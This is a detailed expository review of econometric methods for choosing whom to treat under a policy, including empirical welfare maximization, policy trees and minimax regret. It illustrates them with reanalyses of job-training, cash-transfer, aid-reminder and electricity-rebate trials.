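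A planner who is free to choose the class of rules can use the data to do so. Eric Mbakop and Max Tabord-Meehan (2021) consider a series of increasingly complex classes and subtract a penalty for complexity from each rule's estimated welfare. In one version, the planner uses part of the sample to find the best rule in each class and the rest to compare these rules. Opocher notes that the resulting guarantee is nearly as good as if the planner had known from the start which class contained the best rule.

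A budget makes the problem harder if the planner has to estimate costs. Liyang Sun proved that, even in very large samples, no method can guarantee both near-optimal welfare and spending within the budget across all plausible populations. Sun instead proposes allowing overspending but penalizing it in the objective, as if the planner had to borrow the difference.

### Doubly robust scores and policy trees

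Kitagawa and Tetenov's main result assumes that the planner knows the propensity score, as in a trial. If the planner has to estimate it flexibly, the guarantee is weaker, because regret may fall only as fast as the error in the estimated score.

In 2021, Susan Athey and Stefan Wager avoided this problem with a method that Opocher describes in detail. They replace the weighted outcomes with doubly robust scores, computed with cross-fitting, and choose the rule that maximizes the total score of the people it would treat. Because errors in the outcome models and the propensity score multiply, regret still falls at the √(v/n) rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even if each error shrinks only a little faster than n^(−1/4). The bound depends on the variance of the scores instead of the full range of outcomes, so a few extreme but very rare outcomes matter less. However, the guarantee is asymptotic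 and, unlike Kitagawa and Tetenov's, does not limit regret at a given sample size.

Shallow decision trees are a popular policy class for this method. A policy tree divides people using one or two yes-or-no questions, such as "under 30?" and "more than twelve years of school?", and assigns a treatment to each resulting group. Suppose training has an average net effect of $1,750. Splitting by age gives two halves with effects of $3,000 and $500, while splitting by schooling gives 80% with an effect of $2,300 and 20% who lose $450. A causal tree, which looks similar but is built to find variation in effects, would split by age. A policy tree would split by schooling because excluding the 20% raises average welfare by $90, whereas both age groups should be trained.

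If training helps young people with more schooling and older people with less, and harms everyone else by the same amount, neither age nor schooling alone separates those who gain from those who lose. An algorithm that picks the best first question before considering the second may therefore miss the pattern. With only two levels of questions, a computer can check every combination instead.

### Estimating effects first

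The main alternative to searching for a rule is to estimate τ(x) and treat everyone whose estimate is positive, which econometricians call a plug-in rule. The two approaches can produce different rules even with unlimited data.

Suppose three equally large groups with low, medium and high schooling have true net effects of training of −$100, −$100 and $1,400. The straight line that best fits these effects predicts −$350, $400 and $1,150. A plug-in rule based on the line assigns the medium group to training by mistake, and a larger sample won't correct this. A search over schooling cut-offs finds the best rule, which is to train only the high group.

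The line is off by $250 for both the low and the high groups, but those errors don't affect the decision because the predictions have the right sign. Least squares still gives them the same weight as equally large errors where the effect is near zero, and accuracy there does matter for the decision.

How many people have effects near zero also determines how fast a planner can learn. Kitagawa and Tetenov describe this with a margin condition, under which the share of people whose effect is smaller than t in either direction is at most proportional to t^α for small t. A larger α means fewer people near zero. If the policy class also contains the best possible rule, worst-case regret falls at the rate

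(v / n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

With α = 1, halving regret takes about 2.8 times as much data instead of four times as much. If nobody falls within some distance of zero, it takes about twice as much.

A flexible plug-in rule can eventually find the best rule of any shape, while a search is limited to the class of rules it searches. The plug-in rule suits problems with few covariates, smooth effects and no need for a simple rule. Like other flexible estimates of effects, it improves more slowly with more covariates. When α = 1 and the outcome functions are moderately smooth (β = 2 in the paper's notation), halving the plug-in rule's worst-case regret takes 2.8 times as much data with two covariates but about 11 times as much with ten. The rate for empirical welfare maximization doesn't depend directly on the number of covariates.

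Kitagawa and Tetenov warn against concluding from this that their own method is better. The two rates hold for different sets of populations, and the assumptions behind the faster search rate exclude the populations in which the plug-in rule converges most slowly. They regard the approaches as complementary. Flexible plug-in rules also tend to produce patchy treatment regions, which an agency would struggle to explain to applicants.

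### Why the winner looks too good

A planner who picks the rule with the highest estimated welfare tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. In the cell where training loses $100 per member, the agency trains people only in samples where the estimated gain is positive, and in those samples the estimate averages $83. The agency then trains people it should not and expects a gain where there will be a loss.

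Comparing more rules increases the bias. If ten rules each have a true gain of $500 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of $100, the highest estimate averages about $654. Real policy classes contain many similar rules whose errors are correlated, so the bias grows more slowly than the number of rules.

Sample splitting removes the bias, as it does for honest trees. Opocher demonstrates this with the experiment on cash grants to business owners in Amravati. On 60% of the sample, the best rule with one cut-off for age and one for the neighbours' ranking gave grants to owners older than 29.5 who ranked above the 71st percentile. On the remaining 40%, the results were:

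| Policy | Average profit (rupees) | Cost relative to treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No grants | 4,197 | 0 |
| Targeted grants | 5,218 | 0.25 |
| Grants for everyone | 5,490 | 1 |

Targeting raised profits by 1,021 rupees compared with no grants, with a 95% confidence interval from 91 to 1,951. It earned 271 rupees less than grants for everyone, but that comparison was inconclusive, with an interval from −1,240 to 697. Another random split could have produced different cut-offs.

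**Lower confidence bounds.** A planner may also want a figure that welfare will probably exceed. For a single rule fixed in advance, the usual 95% lower bound is the estimated welfare minus 1.645 standard errors. Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, seek a lower bound on the welfare of the best rule in a class. A lower bound for any rule in the class is also a lower bound for the best rule, because the best rule does at least as well.

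A slightly worse rule can have a higher lower bound on welfare. In one of their examples, treatment helps one group a little and harms another a little, and outcomes have a variance of 10 without treatment and 1 with it. The best rule leaves the second group untreated, which makes the rule's welfare hard to estimate. Treating everyone gives slightly lower welfare, but that welfare is much easier to estimate. With 10,000 people, two equal groups, even odds of treatment and effects of 0.02 in either direction, the lower bound is about 0.445 for the best rule and 0.467 for treating everyone.

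This can happen only if the margin condition fails, so that too many people have effects near zero. Ponomarev and Semenova therefore suggest choosing a small set of plausible rules and combining their bounds, correcting for having considered several. The resulting bound on what the best rule could achieve helps a planner decide whether targeting could be worth the effort, but it does not guarantee that the rule the planner selects will do as well.

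Another method, proposed in 2026 by Victor Chernozhukov, Sokbae Lee, Adam Rosen and Liyang Sun and also reviewed by Opocher, accounts for uncertainty by choosing the rule with the highest lower confidence bound on welfare. This favors rules whose estimated welfare is both high and precise, so a lucky estimate for a small group is less likely to determine the choice.

### Prior beliefs or worst cases

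A Bayesian planner begins with a probability distribution over possible effects and updates it with the data. Suppose that, based on experience with similar courses, the agency expects a gain of about $200 in a cell, with a standard deviation of $100. The trial then shows a loss of $50, with a standard error of $141. The earlier evidence is twice as precise as the trial and gets twice the weight, so the updated estimate is a gain of about $117 and the agency trains people in the cell. Under an empirical success rule, the agency would not train them, because that rule uses only the trial result.

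The difficulty is finding a prior that other people will accept. Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, places a very flexible prior on the distribution of the data instead of specifying beliefs about effects. In the default version, a computer gives every participant a random weight, finds the best rule in the reweighted data and repeats this many times. The results show how much the best rule and its welfare vary. If 95% of the repetitions assign an applicant to training, the case for training that applicant is much stronger than if 55% do.

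Ye proves that regret under this method falls at the same rate as under empirical welfare maximization, which is the method's limiting case when the prior carries no weight. In simulations based on an experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bednets, the two methods had similar regret, so the main gain is a description of uncertainty rather than a better rule. The method can also compare policy classes, and it strongly favoured decision trees over linear rules in both the bednet data and a job-training trial. That comparison concerns the best rule in each class, but the class with the better one may also be harder to learn from.

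The method does not correct the upward bias in the estimated welfare of the winning rule. Each repetition picks the winner again, and the average of the winners' welfare is at least as high as the highest average welfare of any single rule. Ye found that the usual welfare estimates, which are already too high on average, tended to lie below the middle of the Bayesian distribution.

Minimax regret needs no prior, but adding an option that the planner won't choose can change the choice between the others. Herman Chernoff criticized this odd feature in 1954, according to lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre. For example, course A might gain $600 in a boom and nothing in a slump, while course B gains nothing in a boom and $500 in a slump. The largest regret is $500 for A and $600 for B, so the planner picks A. A third option, course C, loses $1,000 in a boom and gains $900 in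 a slump. With C available, the largest regret becomes $900 for A, $600 for B and $1,600 for C, so the planner switches to B. Leonard Savage's axioms, also from 1954, imply that a rational planner should maximize expected utility under subjective probabilities, which rules out such reversals. Critics have questioned those axioms too.

Worst-case reasoning is most useful where data can't settle the question even in principle, for example when trial participants may differ from the people the agency serves. Suppose the average effect in the two populations could differ by up to b dollars. Stoye's 2012 result implies that the agency should ignore this possible difference when b is small. With a standard error of $141, it should follow the sign of the estimate as long as b is below about $177. If b is $300 and the estimate is a gain of $100, under one minimax-regret rule the agency trains the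 cell with a probability of 70%. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in such cases there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which sometimes randomize, and they identify the one that randomizes least often. Opocher doubts that many policymakers would agree to decide by lottery.

### What a guarantee covers

In the cell where training loses $100 per member, the agency chooses correctly in 76% of samples and loses nothing. In the rest it loses the full $100. Regret is the average loss across samples, $24, although no single sample produces that loss. Opocher stresses that regret therefore measures how well a method of producing recommendations performs, not how good the recommendation from one particular sample is.

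A planner who cares about this variation can penalize large losses more heavily, as Toru Kitagawa, Sokbae Lee and Chen Qiu do by averaging the squared loss. Under their minimax rule, the fraction of the group treated rises smoothly with the estimated effect. It is half when the estimate is zero and about 92% when the estimate is one standard error above zero.

Opocher also questions the worst cases, because the populations used to prove that a bound is tight are often artificial, like the one in which training does maximum good to half the people and maximum harm to the rest. The agency's data may rule out such a population, and a method designed to guard against it may then no longer be the best choice. Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case over only the populations that remain possible given the data.

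Isaiah Andrews and Jiafeng Chen proposed a related method in 2025 that bounds the regret of the recommendation. The planner finds the set of populations that fit the data at a chosen confidence level and reports the largest regret the recommendation could have in any of them. If the agency sees an estimated gain of $83 with a standard error of $141, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −$194 to $360. The agency can then report that, compared with the better choice, training the cell would lose at most $194 per member and leaving it untrained would lose at most $360.

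## Reanalysed trials: what targeting on effects has gained

Theoretical results bound how much a planner can lose by working from a sample, but the gain from targeting in a real programme depends on how much effects vary with the available covariates. Researchers estimate that gain by reanalysing completed randomized trials. As in empirical welfare maximization, they can score a rule that was never used from the outcomes of participants who happened to receive the treatment it would have assigned.

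Such an estimate applies only to targeting on recorded covariates among people like the trial's participants. A planner cannot infer from it what the same rule would achieve elsewhere or how much private information would add.

### Job training in the United States

The best-known example uses the National JTPA Study, a trial of services under the Job Training Partnership Act. In their 2017 working paper, Kitagawa and Tetenov reanalysed data on 11,204 adults aged 22 and over. A lottery made two thirds of them eligible for 18 months of training, job-search help and other services. The outcome was each person's total earnings over the next 30 months.

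Kitagawa and Tetenov used only two covariates, years of education and earnings in the year before the trial. They left out race, gender and age because policymakers usually cannot use them. Officials can generally verify education and earnings. If applicants could misreport them to get into the programme, the estimates would no longer hold.

The rules decide who is eligible, not who enrols, so both the gains and the average cost of $774 per eligible person take into account people who never took up the offer. Kitagawa and Tetenov searched two policy classes. A quadrant rule sets one cut-off for education and one for earnings, and a linear rule compares a weighted sum of the two with a single cut-off. They compared these with plug-in rules from a linear regression and from a kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of people with similar covariates. The table gives gains per member of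 the population, relative to making nobody eligible.

| Rule | Share eligible, cost ignored | Gain | Share eligible, cost counted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
| Best quadrant rule | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Linear regression plug-in | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Kernel regression plug-in | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

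After costs, the best linear rule gains $327 more per person than making everyone eligible, nearly doubling the programme's net benefit. But the 95% interval for the net gain runs from −$259 to $1,028 when everyone is eligible and from −$107 to $1,532 under the linear rule, so it isn't clear that the services were worth their cost. These intervals compare each rule with treating nobody, so they do not test whether one rule beats another.

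The point estimates are also too favourable, because Kitagawa and Tetenov scored each rule on the data they had used to choose it. With costs ignored, the linear rule excludes 10% of people and raises the gain by $251 per head, which implies that eligibility would reduce the excluded people's earnings by about $2,500 each. Under the kernel rule, the excluded 18% would have to lose about $3,900 each. Losses that large are hard to believe from an offer that people could turn down, so much of the apparent gain from these exclusions is probably noise.

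One of the quadrant figures also looks wrong. The rule that covers 83% of people gains about $1,330 when its cost is added back, but the rule that is supposed to be best when costs are ignored gains only $1,277.

The methods also favour different people. The best linear rule gives priority to those with low previous earnings, while the linear regression predicts larger gains for those with high previous earnings. The regression may be misspecified, which in theory can reverse the ranking, but the search for the best linear rule may equally have fitted chance variation. The trial supports making most applicants eligible, but it is much weaker evidence about which ones to leave out.

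### Need or effects

Most programmes with limited places target on need and do not estimate effects. They treat the people they expect to do worst without treatment. Sharma and Wilder call this risk-based targeting and give homelessness services and humanitarian aid as examples.

Anti-poverty programmes in low- and middle-income countries often measure need with a proxy means test. Because household income and consumption are expensive to measure and hard to verify, the agency measures them only in a sample survey. It then fits a formula that predicts them from traits an official can check, such as household size or ownership of livestock or a radio, applies the formula to everyone, and gives benefits to the households with the lowest predictions. The formula usually comes from a single survey, so it describes who was poor at the time, and some of those households will be better off a year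 later.

A planner who cares about inequality has a reason to consider both need and effects. Suppose the planner averages a concave function, U, of people's outcomes. For small effects, the welfare gain from treating someone is approximately

U′(Y(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)).

The first factor is the value of an extra dollar to that person, and the second is the number of dollars that treatment adds. If treatment adds the same amount for everyone, the planner can rank people by need alone. If the planner values every dollar equally, only effects matter. In all other cases the ranking depends on how need and effects are related, which only data can show.

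### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examines this trade-off in a trial in Siaya County, a poor rural area in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Households in the other villages received nothing. The analysis covers 4,749 thatched-roof households in both groups of villages.

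Haushofer and colleagues predicted need and effects from the same 16 traits, chosen to resemble those in real proxy means tests. The traits included household size, children, elderly members, livestock, land, and meals eaten the day before. A random forest predicted each household's consumption per person without a transfer, and a causal forest predicted how much the transfer would add to the household's total consumption. The researchers randomly assigned the date of the follow-up survey, from 9 to 31 months after the transfers were due to start, so they could average both predictions over nearly two years. They did the same for assets and income.

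They then compared the neediest half of households with the half that had the largest predicted effects. The models that sorted a household had not used its own outcome, and the comparison used actual outcomes in each half, not the models' predictions:

| Outcome | Level without a transfer: neediest half relative to most-affected half | Effect of the transfer: most-affected half relative to neediest half |
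|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 45% lower | 64% larger |
| Assets | 84% lower | 22% larger |
| Income | 47% lower | 19% larger |

Household size was the best predictor of both. Larger households gained more from the same transfer, and without it they would also have been better off per person than smaller ones. One possible reason is that a household with several working adults can spare one for a risky venture.

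The evidence for the trade-off is strongest for consumption, but even there it is not conclusive. The transfer raised household consumption by $159 more in the most-affected half than in the neediest half, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Under Haushofer and colleagues' preferred method, the 95% interval runs from a $268 advantage for the most-affected half to a $31 advantage for the neediest half. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that the transfer affected every household's consumption equally, but found no clear variation in effects on assets or income.

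**How redistributive the planner must be.** Haushofer and colleagues gave the planner the utility function (1 − e^(−αy))/α, where a larger α means that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as y rises. The planner would be indifferent between the two halves at an α of 0.012 for consumption and income and 0.010 for assets. Someone with the same attitude to their own money would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $36 to $38. Participants in a laboratory experiment in Nairobi had an average α of about 0.001, which corresponds to $49. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting need alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

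A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that the two policies are closer. Targeting by need does better if an extra dollar is worth more than 1.64 times as much in the neediest half as in the most-affected half. Suppose that doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, which is a common and moderate assumption. Average consumption per person without a transfer was $503 in the neediest half and $911 in the other, so a dollar would be worth about 1.8 times as much in the neediest half. This calculation ignores variation within each half, and Haushofer and colleagues report similar results with the family of utility functions that includes this one. Still, a planner with fairly ordinary views about inequality might find it hard to choose between the two policies.

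A planner can also combine the two predictions. Even at α = 0.015, where targeting on need alone beats targeting on effects alone, households outside the neediest half made up 64% of the best half to treat when the outcome was consumption, 49% for assets and 41% for income.

The trade-off also depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often family members skipped meals, the transfer helped the neediest half as much as the most-affected half. But it raised total food consumption about twice as much in the most-affected half. Haushofer and colleagues trust the total more, because every household received the same sum and larger households had to divide it among more people.

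**Why simpler models gave other answers.** Proxy means tests have traditionally relied on ordinary regression. Haushofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary regression and with LASSO, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. Both methods predicted outcomes with and without a transfer and took the difference as the effect. For a planner with α = 0.001, these were the effects on consumption in the half that each method chose:

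| Method | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | $325 | $443 |
| LASSO | $498 | $355 |
| Ordinary regression | $816 | $354 |

The households chosen by ordinary regression gained less than half of what it predicted. If such a model happens to underestimate what some kind of household consumes without a transfer, those households look needier than they are, and the transfer also appears to help them more. This error makes need and treatment effects appear positively correlated. A planner who trusted the regression would see almost no trade-off between helping the neediest households and helping those that gain most, and would choose somewhat needier households without realising that this reduced the transfers' impact.

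Each dollar transferred also raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50, so a household's outcome depended partly on whether its neighbours were treated. If everyone gains about equally from this extra activity, the comparison between the two halves still holds. Haushofer and colleagues found no strong evidence that some kinds of household gained more from it than others, but their tests were indirect and used smaller samples.

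### Reminders to renew student aid

In Kenya, the neediest households still gained a good deal from treatment. But *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a trial in which targeting on need did worse than assigning treatment at random.

American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural research organisation, ran a trial with 25,167 community-college students who had not renewed by February. A random half received extra texts and emails designed to make them plan ahead and think about what they stood to lose. The reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%.

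Athey and colleagues asked how much of this gain the university would have kept if it could have reminded only half of the students. The covariates came from student records and included age, grades and credits earned. The estimates for each strategy come from students whose data had played no part in building it:

| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full gain kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
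| Those least likely to file without one | under a third | – |
| A random half | 50% | – |
| Those with the largest effects, by causal forest | 68% | 60% to 77% |
| Those with the largest effects, by a simpler model | 75% | 67% to 84% |

Sending reminders first to the students *most* likely to file also worked well, and it beat the causal forest when a large share of students received them. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is a weak push that works mainly on people already close to acting. For example, students who had dropped out mid-year responded less than those still enrolled.

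The simpler model first uses a random forest to predict each student's chance of filing without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder raises every student's log-odds of filing, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. An increase that raises a 37% chance to 43% also raises 50% to 56%, but it raises 5% only to about 6% and 95% only to about 96%. The students to remind first are therefore those whose predicted chance is near 50%.

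The simpler model beat the causal forest because a student's chance of filing is much easier to predict than the effect of a reminder. It predicts that chance and converts it into an effect with a single assumed curve, which happened to fit these students. The forest had to learn small differences in effects from noisy data, and its predictions exaggerated them somewhat. In simulations where effects varied much more, the forest did better than the simpler model.

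Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone from filing, so a university that can remind everyone at negligible cost should do so. If it can't, targeting only limits the loss from leaving some students out. The estimates may be more useful for identifying students whom reminders barely help, because those students may need a different message.

The trial ran again in 2018 with 40,638 students at five colleges, and the average effect was 12.1 points, almost twice as large as in 2017. A difference is unsurprising because both the colleges and the messages had partly changed, but it shows that estimates from one year may not hold in the next. The comparison of targeting strategies uses only the 2017 students. Building a rule on one year's data and scoring it on the next year's would be a harder test than holding back part of the same year's data.

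### Five trials side by side

Each of these studies concerns a single programme, whereas *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) applies one method to five trials. It uses half of each dataset to predict need and effects from participants' covariates, and the other half to estimate what each targeting strategy would have achieved. The effect predictions come from a random forest trained on doubly robust scores.

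| Treatment | People | Outcome | Targeting on effects compared with need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | Test scores | Clearly better |
| National Supported Work job training | 722 | Earnings | Better, but within the margin of error |
| Large grants to very poor households in India | 796 | Household spending | No clear difference |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | 401 | Headache severity | No clear difference |
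| Licorice gargle before surgery | 236 | Throat pain | No clear difference |

In four of the trials, people in greater need seemed to gain more on average. In the job-training trial, need and gains were unrelated. The intervals are so wide that hardly any of this is statistically significant. Targeting on need tended to do better than a lottery, but the difference was within the margin of error in every trial.

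Targeting on effects clearly won in only one trial, which was by far the largest. This fits Sharma and Wilder's view that most trials have too few people, or too few informative covariates, to predict effects well. A few hundred participants are enough to estimate an average effect but rarely enough to rank people by their individual effects. The three null results therefore don't show that effects were the same for everyone.

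To see what better predictions might achieve, Sharma and Wilder ranked people by doubly robust scores, which use each person's observed outcome. Targeting on effects then beat targeting on need by a wide margin in all five trials. They say that no planner could do this in practice and that they meant it to imitate a very accurate model.

The imitation greatly overstates the gain from targeting, though, because a score reflects luck as well as the effect of treatment, and Sharma and Wilder judged the ranking by scores that contained the same luck. Suppose training adds exactly $1,000 to everyone's earnings, so that no ranking can be better than any other, and scores vary around $1,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000. The fifth of people with the highest scores would average about $29,000, and targeting would appear to produce an enormous gain. An accurate estimate of τ(x) would surely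 help in some of these trials, but this test can't show by how much.

Many planners have only observational data, where confounding may bias estimates of effects. Sharma and Wilder tested whether targeting on biased estimates is still better than targeting on predictions of need. They created bias by deleting the treated people with the highest scores and the untreated people with the lowest, up to 40% of each group. With rankings based on people's own scores, targeting on effects still did at least as well as targeting on need for a planner who maximizes average welfare. They take this as an argument for making more use of large administrative datasets, even at some risk of bias.

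That conclusion depends on the generous test, in which the biased rankings also used people's own outcomes. When the predictions used covariates alone, the advantage in the Tennessee trial shrank and eventually disappeared as the bias grew. Most of the other trials showed little advantage to begin with. The deletions also represent only one kind of confounding, and real selection may distort the estimates in other ways.

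**Inequality aversion.** Sharma and Wilder also gave more weight to gains for people in greater need, measuring the extra weight by comparing someone at the 75th percentile of need with someone at the 25th. In the Tennessee trial, using predictions from covariates and with 5% of the data deleted, targeting on need did better only if the planner valued a gain to the needier child about 12 times as much. The ratio fell to 4.5 with 10% deleted and to 1.3 with 35% deleted. In the trials of grants and throat pain, targeting on need did at least as well without any extra weight. How egalitarian a planner must be to prefer targeting on need thus depends heavily on how well the data predict effects.

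### The case for need

Part of the case for targeting on need is that an agency can learn to predict need from anyone who went untreated, whereas it never observes anyone's effect. In the student-aid trial, for example, the best way to find the students with large effects was to start by predicting who would file anyway. But need is not always easy to predict. In Kenya, the half of households that the random forest predicted to be neediest contained only 63% of those whose measured consumption was below the median, compared with the 50% a lottery would have captured. The households had already passed one poverty screen, which left fewer differences from which to predict need.

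Targeting on need also requires no trial. An agency can use records from before the programme existed and start helping people at once. A trial takes time and money, and officials may consider it wrong to withhold help from people in distress to learn who benefits most. Where no trial exists, need may be a sensible guess about effects. People in greater need benefited more in most of the five trials, and the immunization package in Haryana also did most for villages where few children had been vaccinated. But the student-aid trial shows that targeting on need can do worse than choosing people at random. The opposite rule, reminding first the students who were most likely to file, would have worked well there, but nobody could have known that without the experiment.

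Some people believe that the worst off have the first claim on help, even if others would gain more from it. This moral argument does not depend on any of these estimates. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison assumes a planner who judges a policy only by its outcomes, and that a planner with other commitments may prefer to target vulnerability directly. Putting more weight on gains to the poor does not fully answer the argument, because a poor person who gains nothing measurable still gets no priority.

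Haushofer and colleagues also worry that their own method, targeting on effects, would favour people who already have more opportunities. Households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults gained less from the cash than others did, so a planner using this method would pass over many of them. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that such households might need larger or longer support, or a different kind of help, while the cash goes to those who can do most with it. Their trial tested only one-off transfers of a fixed size, so it cannot show whether these alternatives would work better.

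## Experiments that let some participants choose

Researchers can reanalyse trials to see what targeting on covariates would have gained, but to measure what private information adds, they have to give some participants a real choice.

### Three arms instead of two

One design assigns people at random to three arms. Everyone in the first arm gets the treatment, nobody in the second does, and people in the third decide for themselves. Let W̄₁, W̄₀ and W̄ₛ be mean welfare in these arms, respectively, and let p be the share of people in the third arm who take the treatment.

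The untreated arm and the choice arm differ only in what happens to takers, so comparing them gives

effect among takers = (W̄ₛ − W̄₀) / p.

The treated arm and the choice arm differ only in what happens to non-takers, which gives

effect among non-takers = (W̄₁ − W̄ₛ) / (1 − p).

A trial with only two arms can supply at most one of these figures. Many trials of voluntary programmes, such as the JTPA study, offer places to a random share of applicants and turn the rest away. These trials measure the effect among people who accept a place, but a planner considering whether to make the programme compulsory also needs the effect among people who would decline.

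Medical statisticians call the design a doubly randomized preference trial. They have mostly used it to find out whether the act of choosing a treatment affects patients' health. Both formulas rely on the assumption that it does not.

### Rebates for saving electricity in Japan

Japanese households pay the same price for electricity at all hours, although it costs far more to supply on a hot afternoon. In the summer of 2020, Ida and colleagues worked with Japan's environment ministry to test a rebate in the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. For one week in late August, a participating household earned 100 yen, about a dollar, for every kilowatt-hour it saved between 1 pm and 5 pm. The researchers measured savings against the household's average use at those hours in July. They kept this formula secret until August so that nobody could raise their baseline by using more electricity in July.

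The researchers enrolled 1,486 of the experiment's 3,870 households in the programme and left out 1,577. The other 807 had about two weeks to join by email or prepaid postcard, and 37% did. No household could lose money by joining, so many of those that didn't join probably stayed out through inertia or to avoid the bother. Compulsory treatment was also mild here, since an enrolled household could ignore the rebate. The planner bore the cost of enrolling households that did not respond to it.

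**Counting welfare.** Ida and colleagues assume that a kilowatt-hour costs households 25 yen but costs 125 yen to supply at peak times. The first unit that a household gives up was worth about 25 yen to it, so society gains 100 yen. With a rebate of 100 yen, the household stops at the unit that is worth 125 yen to it, where society gains nothing. If demand is a straight line, the average gain is 50 yen per kilowatt-hour. Lower peak demand also saves the cost of building power plants, which the researchers value at 9,425 yen per kilowatt, the reference price in Japan's first capacity auction. Running the programme costs 291 yen per household. The net gain from enrolling a household is therefore

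50 × (kilowatt-hours saved) + 9,425 × (cut in peak load, in kilowatts) − 291.

The rebate payment itself does not appear because it only moves money from the programme to the household.

By a rough calculation, a household that cuts its load by 40 watts throughout the week's 28 peak hours saves 1.12 kilowatt-hours, worth 56 yen, and frees capacity worth 377 yen. The assumed value of capacity thus accounts for about seven eighths of the benefit. To cover the cost of enrolling it, a household has to cut its load by about 27 watts, or 7% of average peak use.

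**Five policies.** The researchers searched for the best rule with empirical welfare maximization. Their policy class was decision trees with up to six levels of questions. The trees could use five covariates: afternoon use relative to the hours before, afternoon use relative to the hours after, household income, the number of people at home on weekdays, and how capable the household felt of saving energy. These were the estimated gains:

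| Policy | Net gain per household (yen) | Standard error | Share who take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol no one | 0 | – | 0% |
| Enrol everyone | 121 | 99 | 100% |
| Let everyone choose | 181 | 112 | 37% |
| Enrol or exclude, by covariates | 186 | 67 | 52% |
| Enrol, exclude or let choose, by covariates | 477 | 87 | 49% |

Without targeting, the programme might not have been worth its cost. Targeting on covariates alone did no better than letting everyone choose. Combining the two gained 291 yen more than covariates alone, with a standard error of 79. Both targeted policies enrolled about half of all households, so the extra gain came from enrolling different households rather than more of them.

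The mixed policy excludes 24% of households, enrols 31% and lets 45% choose. The excluded households tend to be richer and larger and to feel less able to save energy. Their average income is 7.9 million yen, compared with 6.0 million for those the policy enrols and 5.7 million for those it lets choose.

**Takers and non-takers.** In the whole sample, the two formulas give an average effect of 181 / 0.372 = 486 yen among takers and (121 − 181) / 0.628 = −95 yen among non-takers. On average, then, households sorted themselves in the direction the planner wanted. But dividing by the take-up rate magnifies the sampling error, and the 95% interval for takers runs from about −105 to 1,077 yen.

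Ida and colleagues then estimated both effects separately for households that the rule would exclude, enrol or allow to choose:

| Option under the mixed policy | Effect among takers (95% interval) | Effect among non-takers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | −738 (−1,795 to 319) | −69 (−843 to 705) |
| Enrol | −187 (−1,293 to 919) | 600 (94 to 1,107) |
| Let choose | 2,203 (1,346 to 3,060) | −742 (−1,230 to −254) |

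The signs of these estimates fit the theory of when to treat, exclude or let people choose. In the group that should choose, enrolling those who join produces a large gain, while enrolling those who stay out would produce a loss. In the group that the rule enrols, the gain comes from households that would not sign up themselves, so letting people choose would lose that gain. In the excluded group, enrolling the households that would sign up appears to produce a net loss, although the interval includes zero.

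The takers in the choice group make up 17% of all households but account for about four fifths of the policy's total gain. The case for the mixed policy therefore depends largely on whether the figure of 2,203 yen is right.

There are reasons to doubt it. Adding back the cost of enrolment gives a gross benefit of 2,494 yen, six times that of the average enrolled household. By the rough calculation above, the average enrolled household cut its peak load by a tenth, so these takers would have cut theirs by around 60%. That seems too much for a group average, though some households might manage it by going out for the afternoon.

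The losses look too large as well. A household that ignores the rebate costs the planner 291 yen, so an average loss of 742 yen would mean that the rebate led non-takers to use more electricity. It is more plausible that they would not have responded, and the interval just includes a loss of 291 yen. The planner should leave them out in either case, but if they would not have responded, enrolling them would lose less than estimated.

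Noise is a likely cause. A six-level tree can divide the sample into 64 groups, averaging about 60 households each. About 13 of the 60 would come from the choice arm, and about five of those 13 would have joined. The rule that does best in such data will partly reflect chance differences.

The estimated welfare of the rule that scores best is too high, so the researchers corrected for this. They evaluated the rule on an artificial sample, which they built by predicting each household's electricity use with random forests and adding resampled prediction errors. In 500 simulated datasets, the uncorrected estimates overstated the mixed policy's advantage over enrolling everyone by 573 yen on average, which is more than the policy's entire gain. With the correction, the average error was −8 yen. This is reassuring, but the simulated households came from models fitted to the same experiment, and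 no one has tested the rule on new households.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In a September 2023 draft, Ida and colleagues put the gain at 388 yen without choice and 551 yen with it, an increase of 42%. The figures here come from the December 2024 revision, in which adding choice more than doubles the gain. The shares of households assigned to each option are the same in both versions, to the nearest percentage point, so the estimates probably changed because the researchers measured welfare differently. The proportional benefit of choice grew mainly because the estimated gain from targeting without choice fell by half. Ida and colleagues published the paper in *Econometrica* in January 2026.

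Some limits would remain even if every estimate were exact. The participants had volunteered in return for 2,000 yen, and they used slightly more electricity and had slightly higher incomes than a random sample of 2,070 other customers in the area. Having accepted one invitation, they may also have been more willing than others to accept a second. The rebate lasted one week, but a power company can build fewer plants only if households respond every time demand peaks. If the long-run value of a cut in electricity use in August were half what the researchers assume, enrolling the average household would lose money.

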